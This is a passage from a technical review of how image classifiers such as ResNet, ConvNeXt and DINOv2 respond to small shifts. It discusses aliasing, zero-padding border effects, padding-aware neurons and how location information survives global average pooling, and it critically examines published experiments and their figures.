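DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Training it on a very large image collection did not make its representation stable.

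ResNet-50's predicted label changed in 5.5% of cases, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version in their crop test.

Label changes alone can be a misleading measure of how stable a network's representation is. Going from the small to the large version of ConvNeXt removes almost half of the label changes but only about a fifth of the changes in the nearest image. The alias-free network, which is based on the small version, removes about three quarters of the label changes and four fifths of the changes in the nearest image. A larger network therefore mostly stabilises the label, while removing aliasing also stabilises the representation.

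The alias-free network also provides an estimate of how much the new content matters. A realistic one-pixel shift is equivalent to a circular shift, which does not affect this network's output, followed by the replacement of at most one row and one column of pixels, less than 1% of the crop. Yet this replacement alone changes the label in about 1% of cases and the nearest image in 3.5%.

In the small ConvNeXt, the corresponding rates are 3.9% and 16.9%. If new pixels affect both networks similarly, they account for roughly a quarter of the small ConvNeXt's label changes and a fifth of its changes in the nearest image. Most of the rest would come from aliasing and zero padding, both of which the alias-free network avoids.

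Shifman and Weiss propose a repair that needs no retraining. It scores every 140 × 140 window of the image using only the pixels in that window, and passes the highest-scoring window to the network. After a small shift, the same window is usually still available and still has the highest score.

For an image of width $n$, windows of width $k$ and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, suppose that the winning window is equally likely to be anywhere. The probability that no shift changes the choice is then at least

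$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The numerator counts the window positions that all shifted versions share, and the denominator counts the positions in all versions combined. With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and $\Delta = 1$, the ratio is $(83/87)^2$, or about 91%. In the experiment, DINOv2 kept the same nearest image for all one-pixel shifts in 95.1% of cases, up from 62.4%, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

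The network becomes more consistent here because it receives exactly the same pixels both times. Its channels are no more equivariant than before, so the method helps a classifier but not a researcher who wants to compare a channel's responses at different positions.

### Stability learned from training data

Training on shifted images can also make a network more consistent. In Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised the consistency of the unmodified VGG network from 88.1% to 96.6%, slightly more than adding the blur did. But the network learns this consistency from its training images, and it may not carry over to other images.

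Azulay and Weiss tested how data augmentation affects stability under shifts by training three ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. One was trained without augmentation, one on shrunken images placed at random positions on a black background, and one on random crops of enlarged images. Augmentation improved stability mainly at the image sizes seen during training. Stability under shifts of large images did not carry over to small ones.

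Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. The consistency of a ResNet-18 trained with circular shifts fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. With blurred pooling instead, it fell from 98.2% to 89.2%, and with adaptive sampling it stayed at 100%. All the networks classified fewer than half of the inverted images correctly, so the network with adaptive sampling sometimes gave an image the same wrong label at every shift.

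This limits what a researcher can conclude about a channel from photographs. If the channel's stability comes from training, it may disappear on a synthetic pattern or an isolated patch.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 pretrained classifiers on a common scale. Instead of shifting an image by a fixed distance, they calculated how quickly the output begins to change as the image starts to move. For a function $f$ and a shift $T_t$ by $t$ pixels, this is

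$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, T'_{-t} f(T_t x)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

Here $T'_{-t}$ moves the output back by the corresponding amount, or leaves it unchanged if it is a list of class scores. The derivative is zero if $f$ is perfectly equivariant. Their error measure is the derivative's squared length, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs. They interpolated between pixels and filled the border by reflection, so the shifts were not circular and no real new content entered at the border.

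More accurate networks tended to have smaller equivariance errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, even though only convolutional networks share one filter across all positions in every layer. Blurred pooling reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but Gruver and colleagues conclude that larger models, more data and better training matter more. In the closest comparison, however, better training alone reduced the error of ResNeXt-50, a network almost identical to ResNet-50, by only about as much as blurred pooling reduced the error of ResNet-50.

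Zhang's results seem to conflict with those of Gruver and colleagues. Doubling the number of layers from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised consistency by only 0.6 percentage points, while the blur raised it by 2.1. But Zhang kept the training data and method the same, and depth is only one of the factors that Gruver and colleagues examined.

Gruver and colleagues also found that errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images unlike anything in the training set. This gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

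Zhang suggests that training doesn't remove the problem by itself because the objective rewards correct labels but doesn't separately reward responding the same way to shifted images. When he let the network adjust the weights of the widest blur during training, its consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

### How a stable label can hide unstable channels

If a network uses global average pooling and a shift changes the average of channel $c$ by $\delta_c$, the gap between the scores of the top class 1 and a competing class 2 changes by

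$$\sum_c (V_{1,c} - V_{2,c})\,\delta_c,$$

where $V_{k,c}$ is again the weight of channel $c$ for class $k$. The network switches to class 2 only if this sum is negative and larger in size than the original gap.

Suppose two channels each have a weight difference of 1. If one falls from 1 to 0.6 and the other rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap is 1.5 both before and after, so the label stays the same although both channels have changed considerably. If the gap is only 0.01, a fall from 1 to 0.98 in a single channel changes the label.

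To check whether such near-ties explained their results, Azulay and Weiss measured the change in the probability of the original top class. For the PyTorch ResNet-50, the average change was 4 percentage points in the crop test and 8.6 on a black canvas. These averages are too large for near-ties alone to explain the results. But a probability combines all the channels, so we can't tell from it which ones changed.

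The nearest-image test has a similar weakness, because a photograph may have two neighbours that are almost equally similar to it. A tiny change in the representation can then change which one is nearest.

Michaeli and colleagues shifted 64 images by half a pixel and compared each layer's feature maps before and after the shift, at the resolution of the original image. For each activation, they divided the difference by the larger of the two magnitudes. The average difference was at least 50% in every layer tested of the standard ConvNeXt and the ConvNeXt with adaptive sampling, and practically zero in the alias-free network. Yet a half-pixel shift left 92% of the standard network's labels unchanged.

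The 50% figure probably overstates how much strong activations change. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a change from 1 to 2, so weak activations could account for much of the average. Even so, the result shows that a network can keep the same label while many of its activations change by a large proportion.

### Equivariance layer by layer

Zhang traced the loss of equivariance through a VGG network with five pooling layers. He used circular padding and applied all 1,024 possible circular shifts to CIFAR-10 images. At each layer, he compared the feature maps of the shifted image with the shifted feature maps of the original image.

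Equivariance was exact for all 1,024 shifts until the first downsampling step. Over the five downsampling steps, the number of shifts with exact equivariance fell to 256, 64, 16, 4 and finally 1, the shift by zero pixels. At other shifts, the maps differed by varying amounts. Blurred pooling made the differences smaller and removed their sharp increases at the downsampling steps.

These measurements confirm the theory inside a trained network, but they combine all channels into one distance, so one unstable channel among hundreds of stable ones would barely affect the result. Zhang used the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two lists of activations and would be zero even if a shift doubled every activation.

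Azulay and Weiss studied the same question by training separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. Shifting the crop by one pixel changed the label predicted from early layers less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This fits a gradual loss of equivariance, although each classifier has its own weights and may use different channels.

They also show individual feature maps as an image moves vertically. In VGG-16, the pattern in the last map changes, but its total seems to stay roughly the same. In the two newer networks, the maps in the last layer respond at one position and not at all at another. A sharply tuned detector on a coarse grid should behave this way, but we can't tell from a few selected maps how common this is.

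Gruver and colleagues divide the error in a network's output among its layers. If $f_i$ is layer $i$ and $J_i$ describes how the layers after it respond to small changes in its output, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{network}) = \sum_i J_i\, \mathcal{L}f_i.$$

They applied this to several pretrained networks using 100 ImageNet images. Downsampling and nonlinearities caused much of the error in the convolutional networks. Their shares of the error were almost the same when the images were rotated or enlarged instead of shifted, which supports the view that aliasing is the common cause. A test that used only whole-pixel shifts missed the contribution of the nonlinearities, which commute with such shifts.

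A layer's contribution to the error depends on both the difference in its response and the effect of that difference on the output, given by the factor $J_i$. A layer contributes nothing if the changes in its channels don't affect the output, however large they are, and a small change can contribute a lot if later layers amplify it. The contributions can also cancel one another, so their sizes needn't add up to the size of the total error.

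Chaman and Dokmanić come closest to measuring single channels. They shifted a CIFAR-10 image diagonally by one pixel and compared individual feature maps from the last three residual layers of ResNet-18, after aligning each pair as closely as a one-pixel shift allowed. Small differences remained with blurred pooling, but none with adaptive sampling. The comparison covers one image and the channels with the most energy in each layer, and the circular padding rules out border effects.

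## Measurements of single channels at the border and in the interior

Labels, read-outs and layer-wide distances combine many channels. Researchers have to examine a single channel's activations cell by cell over many images to see whether it responds differently near the border. Alsallakh and colleagues did this for a traffic-light detector and traced the effect of the border to a missed traffic light. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, examined thousands of channels in three image classifiers and counted those that react to the padding.

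### Lines across a traffic-light detector's feature maps

Alsallakh and colleagues started from a case in which an object detector found a small but clearly visible traffic light in one frame from a car's camera and missed it in the next, although the car's movement had only shifted the light slightly up or down the image. The detector consists of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and a predictor that checks fixed places in the image for objects. To find small objects, the predictor uses the 512 feature maps of the network's eleventh convolutional layer, each with 45 × 80 cells.

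The team averaged each channel's map over all the test scenes. One channel was active mainly in the top half of the image and another mainly over the street. The layout of road scenes could explain these patterns, but both averages also contained lines that matched nothing in the scenes. The same lines appeared in the channels' maps for individual scenes and in the average over all 512 channels. The average over all channels doesn't show how many of them have the lines, since a few strongly affected channels could produce them.

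When the input is a blank image, only the lines remain. They grow from the thin frame that padding creates in the second layer. In that layer, the average activation was lower at the left border than in the interior, and higher at the other three borders. Alsallakh and colleagues link such differences to the layers' average filters, one of which had negative weights on the left and positive weights at the bottom.

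The direction of the effect is harder to explain from an average filter. By the formula given earlier for a constant map, negative weights on the left should raise the response at the left border if the map is positive. An average filter leaves out how active each filter's input is and what normalisation and the ReLU do afterwards, so it can show that the sides differ but not in which direction a given channel's response will change.

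### A visible traffic light with a score of 7%

At each cell, the predictor computes a "traffic light" score and a "background" score, using different weights for each. On a blank image, it correctly chose background everywhere, but in a band of cells near the top, the lines raised the background score and lowered the traffic-light score.

The detector gave a real traffic light inside this band a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When Alsallakh and colleagues moved the scene up or down so that the light left the band, the score was high. They then placed a traffic light at one location after another and recorded the scores. The detector failed exactly where the light lay in the band.

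They next changed the padding from zero to symmetric. The detector now found lights in its former blind spots, and the score was nearly constant across the image, apart from a variation at regular intervals. They attribute this variation to the predictor's fixed grid of candidate boxes, but a sampling-phase effect would look similar. Detection remained difficult at the right and bottom borders, because the image size still made the layers use their padding unevenly.

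Alsallakh and colleagues acknowledge that aliasing can also make a detector lose an object after a small shift. But aliasing would cause misses across the image, not just in one band, and changing the padding wouldn't fix them. The blind spot is therefore one of the clearest cases of a border effect changing a network's output on an ordinary photograph.

It is less clear what happened in the individual channels. Treat the traffic-light score at one cell as a weighted sum of the channels, where $h_c$ is the activation that channel $c$ would have without the border effect and $m_c$ is what the border adds:

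$$\sum_c w_c\,(h_c + m_c) = \sum_c w_c h_c + \sum_c w_c m_c.$$

The last sum can be negative even if every channel that responds to traffic lights has $m_c = 0$. Those channels would then respond to the light as usual, but lines in other channels would outweigh their response. The blank-image scores show that the border lowers the total in the band, but determining whether the channels that detect the light also respond less there would require comparing their activations inside and outside the band.

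Retraining the detector with symmetric padding improved its results on the whole test set. Average precision, which measures how well it finds the lights without false alarms, rose from 80.2% to 83.2% when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 20%. It rose from 49.6% to 57% at a required overlap of 50%, and from 3.7% to 8.4% at 75%. The larger gains under the stricter requirements fit the team's observation that the lines also disturbed the position of the predicted boxes. The team reports similar problems in detectors of faces and masks.

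### Retraining at 225 pixels

The retraining at 225 pixels, which made the padding even and the average filters more symmetric, covered five classifiers. To avoid adding information, Alsallakh and colleagues extended each photograph by one row and one column of a constant value, on randomly chosen sides. Accuracy on ImageNet rose in all five networks:

| Image width | MobileNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
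|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 68.19% | 69.93% | 73.30% | 75.65% | 77.37% |
| 225 | 68.80% | 70.27% | 73.72% | 76.01% | 77.67% |

The gains are small. The same paper reports an accuracy of 76.15% for another ResNet-50 with zero padding and 224-pixel images, half a percentage point above the one in the table. That difference is larger than any of the gains in the ResNets, although the improvement in all five networks is some evidence of a real effect.

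A larger image also gives the network larger feature maps, which might help by itself. As a control, the team retrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at 226 pixels and found no further improvement. They conclude that the gain came from padding the maps evenly. But a 226-pixel image produces maps of the same sizes as a 225-pixel one (113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 cells), and only the first layer uses its padding unevenly. Both explanations therefore predict the same result. A photograph extended to 256 pixels would be a better control, because its last map also has 8 × 8 cells but the padding is uneven at all five downsampling layers.

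Changing the padding while keeping the image size fixed gives better evidence. At 224 pixels, ResNet-18 reached 70.28% accuracy with circular padding, almost the same as with zero padding at 225 pixels. Partial convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.61%.

Any adjustment that training makes to a filter to suit the zeros at the border also applies in the interior of the image. Padding can therefore influence what a channel detects even in cells that no padded value reaches. A test of equivariance wouldn't reveal this influence, because the channel would still respond to the same pattern in the same way across those cells.

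Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, measured the asymmetry in more networks. They average all the filters in a layer, scale the result to unit length, and compare it with its seven rotated and mirrored versions. The score is

$$S(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{2\cdot 7}\sum_{T} \lVert T(\hat K) - \hat K\rVert,$$

where $\hat K$ is the scaled average filter and $T$ runs over the seven transformations. A perfectly symmetric filter scores 1. In VGG-16 and Inception-V3, the inner layers scored high after training on ImageNet. ResNet-18 had sharp drops, mainly at its strided layers. The pooling layers of VGG-16 have no weights to distort.

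The same paper retrained a segmentation network based on ResNet-50 with partial convolution instead of zero padding. When the team shifted an image, 98.06% of the pixels kept their label, up from 95.42% with zero padding, so disagreements fell by more than half. For mirrored images, agreement rose from 91.42% to 93.61%. Accuracy hardly changed. Partial convolution removed both the zeros at the borders and the asymmetry in the filters, so we can't tell which of the two changes made the network more stable.

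Blurred pooling also makes the average filters more symmetric, even with zero padding and 224-pixel images. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest in *Mind the Pad* that the blur softens the step between the image and the zeros. If so, part of the improvement in shift consistency that Zhang measured on ImageNet may come from weaker border effects, not only from reduced aliasing.

### Separating border detectors from edge detectors

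Zero padding creates an edge around every feature map, so an ordinary edge detector will often respond at the border, just as it would to a similar edge in the middle of the image. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues instead looked for channels that respond to the padding more strongly, or more weakly, than to anything in the picture. They call these channels padding-aware neurons.

Their method uses each channel's activations and ignores its weights. It first runs a batch of photographs through the network and sorts the channel's activations into five groups: the top row, bottom row, left column, right column, and centre, which is everything else. In a map of $N \times N$ cells, each border group has $N$ values per image and the centre has $(N-2)^2$.

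The next step compares each border with the centre using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If $F_b(x)$ is the share of border activations that are at most $x$, and $F_c(x)$ is the same share for the centre, the statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_x\, \lvert F_b(x) - F_c(x)\rvert.$$

The measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A high value alone shows only that the channel may detect edges, because every border cell lies on the edge of the padding, while most centre cells contain no edge.

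To make the comparison fair, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues assume that the centre contains at least as many edges as one border. They keep only as many centre values as the border has, first the highest and then the lowest, and repeat the comparison with each set. These repeated comparisons are one-sided, testing whether the border values lie above the highest centre values or below the lowest. A channel counts as padding-aware if, for at least one border, both the full comparison and one of the truncated comparisons exceed 0.5.

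An invented example shows why the truncation works. A map has 14 × 14 cells, with 14 in the left column and 144 in the centre, and 20 of the centre cells lie on real edges.

| Channel | Left column | Centre, on edges | Centre, elsewhere | Gap, full centre | Gap, 14 highest centre values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Border detector | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both channels have a high value in the full comparison, and only the truncated comparison distinguishes them. A real channel in ResNet-50 behaved like the edge detector. Its statistic for the top row was 0.53 when compared with the full centre and 0 when compared with the truncated centre.

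### How many channels react to the padding

The team applied this test to the PyTorch versions of ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the architecture in the Circuits articles, though they studied a separately trained copy. The test covered only filters larger than 1 × 1, since 1 × 1 filters never touch the padding. The last five columns show which sides the channels detected.

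| Network | Padding-aware | Share of filters | Top only | Bottom only | Left only | Right only | Several sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% | 10 | 32 | 8 | 10 | 21 |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% | 47 | 90 | 9 | 6 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% | 7 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 21 |

The counts listed by side for MobileNetV3 add up to 193, not 138. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also report 193 padding-aware channels in ResNet-50 at a looser threshold of 0.4. One of these figures may belong to the other network, or the match may be a coincidence. If the ResNet-50 figure is right, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 more than doubles the count, so the 2% figure depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

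None of the networks has a padding-aware channel in its first layer. Standard ImageNet preprocessing subtracts the average colour, so the zeros around the image look like an ordinary grey. After the first ReLU, zero is the lowest possible value, so it is easier to recognise.

In ResNet-50, three layers contain 69% of the padding-aware channels but only 23% of the filters tested. They are the second 3 × 3 layers in each of the last three stages, and they have 10, 16 and 30 padding-aware channels. The strided 3 × 3 layers that open those stages have 0, 0 and 2. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that information about the border gets mixed with other signals as it passes through the network, so the network has to detect the padding again periodically. The counts fit this idea, especially if downsampling speeds up the loss of border information, but they are not a test of it.

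Channels that detect only the top or only the bottom are three times as common in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet as those that detect only the left or only the right. Zero padding is the same on every side, but photographs differ more from top to bottom than from left to right, so finding the bottom of the picture may be more useful to a network than finding a side. Alternatively, the test may be picking up channels that respond to content, such as grass, rather than to position.

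The truncated centre guards against this second possibility in large maps, where the row just inside the border covers nearly the same grass. It is less effective in a 7 × 7 map, where the next row is centred 32 pixels further in.

### Changing the padding of single channels

Replacing the zeros with reflect padding is a more direct check because it leaves the photograph and the weights unchanged. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues show the result for individual channels of ResNet-50. One channel normally has very low values on all four borders, especially in the corners. Another has high values on the left and right, especially the left, but not at the top or bottom. With reflect padding, the border activations of both channels became indistinguishable from those in the centre. At least these two channels, then, were responding to the zeros rather than to the content near the border.

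The effect on later layers may be smaller than it appears from the activations. The first channel's border values cluster around −10 and −4, so they must have been measured before the ReLU. Unless the normalisation step between the measurement and the ReLU raises these values above zero, the ReLU sets them all to 0. Alsallakh and colleagues recommend examining maps after such steps, partly for this reason.

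To measure the effect on the output, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues gave reflect padding to the 81 padding-aware channels of ResNet-50 and left zero padding everywhere else. As a control, they did the same with 81 randomly chosen other channels from the same layers. For each class $k$, they compared the total probability that the changed and original networks assigned to it over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

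$$\text{ratio}(k) = \frac{\sum_i p_{\text{changed}}(k \mid i)}{\sum_i p_{\text{original}}(k \mid i)}.$$

They call this ratio the odds of the class. It ranged from 0.91 for "drum" and "packet" to 1.10 for "cheetah", and it changed by more than 5% for about a fifth of the 1,000 classes. Nearly all the classes that gained probability were animals, many of them dog breeds. Only one class that lost probability was an animal. In the control, few classes changed at all.

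Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues offer two untested explanations for the pattern. Photographers may frame animals more carefully, which keeps them away from the border, or the network may use the border to memorise difficult training images.

Individual predictions hardly changed. The team ranked the images by the total change in their 1,000 class scores and examined the 5,000 most affected. The two networks assigned different labels to only 67 of these (1.3%), and they gave the same wrong label to each of the 30 most affected images. For the least affected of the 5,000, the total change was about 4, an average of 0.004 per class score, so few label changes would be expected.

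The control shows that the method found the right channels. Only 13 images changed by 4 or more when the random channels received reflect padding, compared with 5,000 for the padding-aware ones. The control doesn't show that the padding-aware channels are especially important to the network. The random channels came from those that failed the test for reacting to padding, so changing the padding was bound to alter them less. A control for importance would have to disturb other channels' border cells by the same amount.

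The swap also doesn't show what would happen in a network trained with reflect padding from the start. Lin and colleagues found that padding disturbed features about as much in such networks as in those trained with zero padding. Training might therefore produce other channels that recognise reflections.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that a row of zeros inserted into an image could activate the padding-aware channels and make the network unpredictable, but they do not report testing this. The channels they found are all in layers after the first, where the padding surrounds feature maps rather than pixels. A black row in a photograph need not produce a row of zeros in those feature maps.

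### What the 2% leaves out

These results can support the usual assumption about channels. About 98% of the filters tested are not padding-aware. In the ResNet-50 layers for which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues show the distribution, the average gap between a border and the full centre was between 0.1 and 0.3, and they conclude that most channels can't distinguish between the two. Someone studying one of these channels could reasonably pool its activations from all positions, perhaps leaving out the outermost cells.

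But a gap of 0.1 to 0.3 is not negligible. If both distributions were normal, with equal standard deviations and means $d$ standard deviations apart, the statistic would be $D = 2\Phi(d/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A value of 0.2 would then correspond to a shift of about half a standard deviation, and the threshold of 0.5 to a shift of about 1.35. Some of the difference must come from the content of the photographs. Even so, many channels could each have a modest border effect well below the threshold, and a read-out that combines them could recover position.

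The method also misses channels that inherit information about the border from earlier layers. One channel in ResNet-50 responds most strongly in the second row from the top, where its 3 × 3 window contains no padding. The response disappears with reflect padding, so an earlier layer must have passed on the information about the border. The test classified this channel as an ordinary edge detector, with a value of 0.66 against the full centre and 0 against the truncated one, because the second row belongs to the centre and contains many of its highest values. *Mind the Pad* found lines well inside the maps of the traffic-light detector, and the test could miss any channel with such a line for the same reason. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) reports that position information in image generators similarly starts at the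 borders of the feature maps and fades towards the centre.

Excluding 1 × 1 filters removes many more channels of this kind. Each block of ResNet-50 ends with a 1 × 1 layer, whose output the network adds to the block's input. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues therefore never tested the channels that a researcher studies in a block's output. Those channels can't detect padding themselves, but they can copy or combine the responses of channels that do.

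Small maps weaken the test further, as the team acknowledges. In a 56 × 56 map, the truncated centre keeps the most extreme 2% of the centre's values. In a 7 × 7 map it keeps 7 out of 25, or 28%, which makes it easier for a border to stand out and inflates the count of padding-aware channels. Padding may also have affected every cell of such a map, in which case the centre no longer shows how the channel would respond without padding, and this can hide border effects. About half of the padding-aware channels in ResNet-50 are in layers with 7 × 7 maps.

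The small effect on ResNet-50's labels may not carry over to other tasks either. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that objects in ImageNet photographs usually lie away from the border, which makes classification less sensitive to disturbances there. ResNet-50 also averages its last feature maps over all positions before classifying, so a disturbance in a few cells has little effect on the label. The traffic-light detector makes a separate prediction at each cell, so a line one or two cells wide can hide an object completely.

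## Experiments on channels that carry position through global pooling

After global average pooling, a simple read-out can often recover an object's location from the averages alone, even though the pooling should remove all location information. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed the method, lists as one of its advantages that it "sums out the spatial information".

### How location can survive an average

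For example, a row of four cells might have three channels. One detects a wheel anywhere in the row, another only in the left half, and the third only in the right half.

| Channel | Wheel in first cell | Average | Wheel in last cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel anywhere | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| Wheel on the left | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Wheel on the right | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

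The pooled vector is (0.25, 0.25, 0) when the wheel is on the left and (0.25, 0, 0.25) when it is on the right. Averaging removes the differences between cells within each channel but keeps the channels separate, so the two one-sided channels still show which side the wheel is on.

A channel that only marks the border can't do this. Suppose its activation is the sum of a wheel response $p_i$ and a fixed mark $m_i$. Its average is then

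$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i + m_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i,$$

which is the same wherever the wheel is. A padding-aware neuron that responds to the border in the same way in every image just adds a constant to the pooled vector. To carry the wheel's location through pooling, a later channel has to combine the mark with the wheel response nonlinearly, as the channel $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_i + m_i - 1)$ does in the earlier example.

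Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses an identity to generalize the condition. When a linear layer follows the pooling, its score is the average of the scores the same layer would give to the individual cells. If moving an object only moves activations to other cells, this average stays the same. Location can therefore reach the pooled vector only if equivariance fails, which happens when a channel responds differently near the border, the sampling phase changes, or part of the object's response falls outside the map.

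### Location in the outputs of ordinary classifiers

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, tested pretrained classifiers on images in which only an object's position changed. They cut 200 objects out of photographs and placed each one at every possible pixel position on a white 224 × 224 canvas. For ResNet-50, they recorded the class scores, which the network computes after global average pooling. For each object, they then trained one linear classifier to tell from these scores whether the object was in the left or right half of the canvas, and another to tell top from bottom.

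With objects resized to 125 × 125 pixels, the classifiers distinguished left from right with 99.2% accuracy and top from bottom with 88.9%, where guessing would give 50%. So the scores of a network trained only to name objects contain a good deal of information about where the object is. But each classifier was given only one object, so the result doesn't show that the same combination of scores gives the location of every object.

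Sampling phase alone can't explain the left–right result. The object has 100 possible horizontal positions, and the total stride is 32. Counting the positions at each phase shows that a classifier given only the phase could be right at most 64% of the time. The border must account for most of the remaining accuracy. This fits Lee and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 with blurred pooling. The blur largely removed the grid pattern that downsampling had left in their similarity maps, but the two accuracies hardly changed, at 99.0% and 89.3%.

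The class scores also remained similar across positions. Their average cosine similarity to the scores for the same object at a reference position was 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the reference. A high value alone is hard to interpret, because a network that gave every object almost the same scores would also reach it. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) therefore compares the similarity of one object at different positions with that of different objects. Without this comparison, some untrained networks look invariant only because they represent all images alike.

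Location information in the pooled vector need not affect the label. *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (2020) trained a VGG-16 to sort 24 unfamiliar objects into two categories, showing them at only one position, then tested it on the same objects up to 160 pixels away. With global average pooling, the network made no errors at any distance, whether or not it was pretrained on ImageNet. Without this pooling, the pretrained network's accuracy fell to about 85%, and a network without pretraining failed a short distance from where it had seen the objects. Sorting 24 known objects into two groups is easy, but the result shows that pooling can keep a label stable over large shifts.

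### A network whose averages name the location

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam et al. trained a network to predict an image's location directly from the channel averages. They placed each CIFAR-10 image in one square of an otherwise black 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 grid. Their network, GAPNet, is a ResNet-18 with one channel per square in its last convolution and no layers after global average pooling, so the average of channel 6, for example, is the score for square 6.

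GAPNet predicted the correct square for 100% of test images on all three grids, with zero, reflect and replicate padding. If the pictures kept their native size of 32 × 32 pixels, neighbouring squares were exactly one total stride apart, so the sampling phase was the same in every square. In that case, the information about location must have come from the border.

Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to find locations, so the supplement to Islam's paper adds a test on frozen networks. The team took one ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and another trained for segmentation, and added a 1 × 1 convolution followed by global average pooling to each. Only the added layers were trained to identify the square. By Karjauv's identity, their output depends only on the channels' averages, yet they could decode location from both networks. Unlike the classifiers Lee and colleagues trained,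 they had to work for many different pictures at once.

### What shuffling the channels tests

Islam's team then tested whether the location information depends on which channel has which average. They built PermuteNet, which randomly shuffles the pooled values before a final linear layer. The shuffle has to vary during training because the linear layer could adapt to a fixed one. The table gives the results with zero padding for naming the square and for naming the object in the picture.

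| Grid | Location by chance | GAPNet, location | PermuteNet, location | GAPNet, object | PermuteNet, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1% | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0% | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Islam et al. conclude that position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while the object's identity largely does not. But the location task has 9, 25 or 49 possible answers, depending on the grid, while the object task always has 10. On the smallest grid, where the numbers are nearly equal, PermuteNet identified the location more accurately than the object. It did lose more accuracy relative to GAPNet on location (21 points) than on objects (9 points), so some difference between the tasks remains. PermuteNet's location accuracy was about 7 times chance on the smallest grid and 10 times chance on the largest.

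A short calculation suggests why the number of answers matters so much. If all channels have the same average $a$, shuffling them changes nothing, and the score of class $k$ is $s_k a + b_k$, where $s_k$ is the sum of that class's weights and $b_k$ is its bias. With $s_k = k$ and $b_k = -k^2/2$, this becomes

$$ka - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{(a-k)^2}{2},$$

which is largest for the whole number $k$ closest to $a$. A network can therefore get any answer past the shuffle by setting all its channels to the answer's number.

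In any other code, the scores averaged over all shuffles still depend only on the overall mean of the channels. The network therefore has to encode its answer in one number, and 49 levels are harder to distinguish than 9 or 10. This would explain why location accuracy falls steeply while object accuracy stays nearly constant, even if networks store both kinds of information in the same way. A fairer comparison would use an object task with 49 classes.

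The same objection applies to the frozen networks, from which the shuffled version failed to decode location. Their channels couldn't adapt to the shuffle, so it would probably have prevented the decoding of object class too, because an ordinary classifier gives each channel its own weight for each class. The part of the team's conclusion that still holds is that differences between channels can carry location through an average, as in the example with the wheels.

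### Training the averages to agree

If the pooled vector carries location, a training objective can penalise it for doing so. Islam's team proposes a loss called AugShift, which uses two crops of the same photograph, with pooled vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$L = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \lambda\,\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the usual classification losses for the two crops, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The paper averages the squared differences over the channels. The network needs no extra layers, and no extra computation after training.

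The table shows ResNet-18's shift consistency for random shifts of up to eight pixels in each direction.

| Training or architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 70.1% | 89.5% |
| Blurred pooling | 92.5% | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| AugShift | 94.8% | 85.6% | 90.2% |

On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, AugShift removed about half of the label changes without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On ImageNet it removed only about 7% of the label changes, and blurred pooling did slightly better.

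These gains don't show that position-carrying channels caused the original instability. The penalty applies to every difference between the pooled vectors, including those from aliasing and from new content in the second crop. The comparison also lacks a network trained on both crops without the penalty, so seeing more shifted images may explain part of the improvement. Since the loss compares averages, it can be low even when a channel's individual cells still respond differently.

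### Removing the channels that change when an image flips

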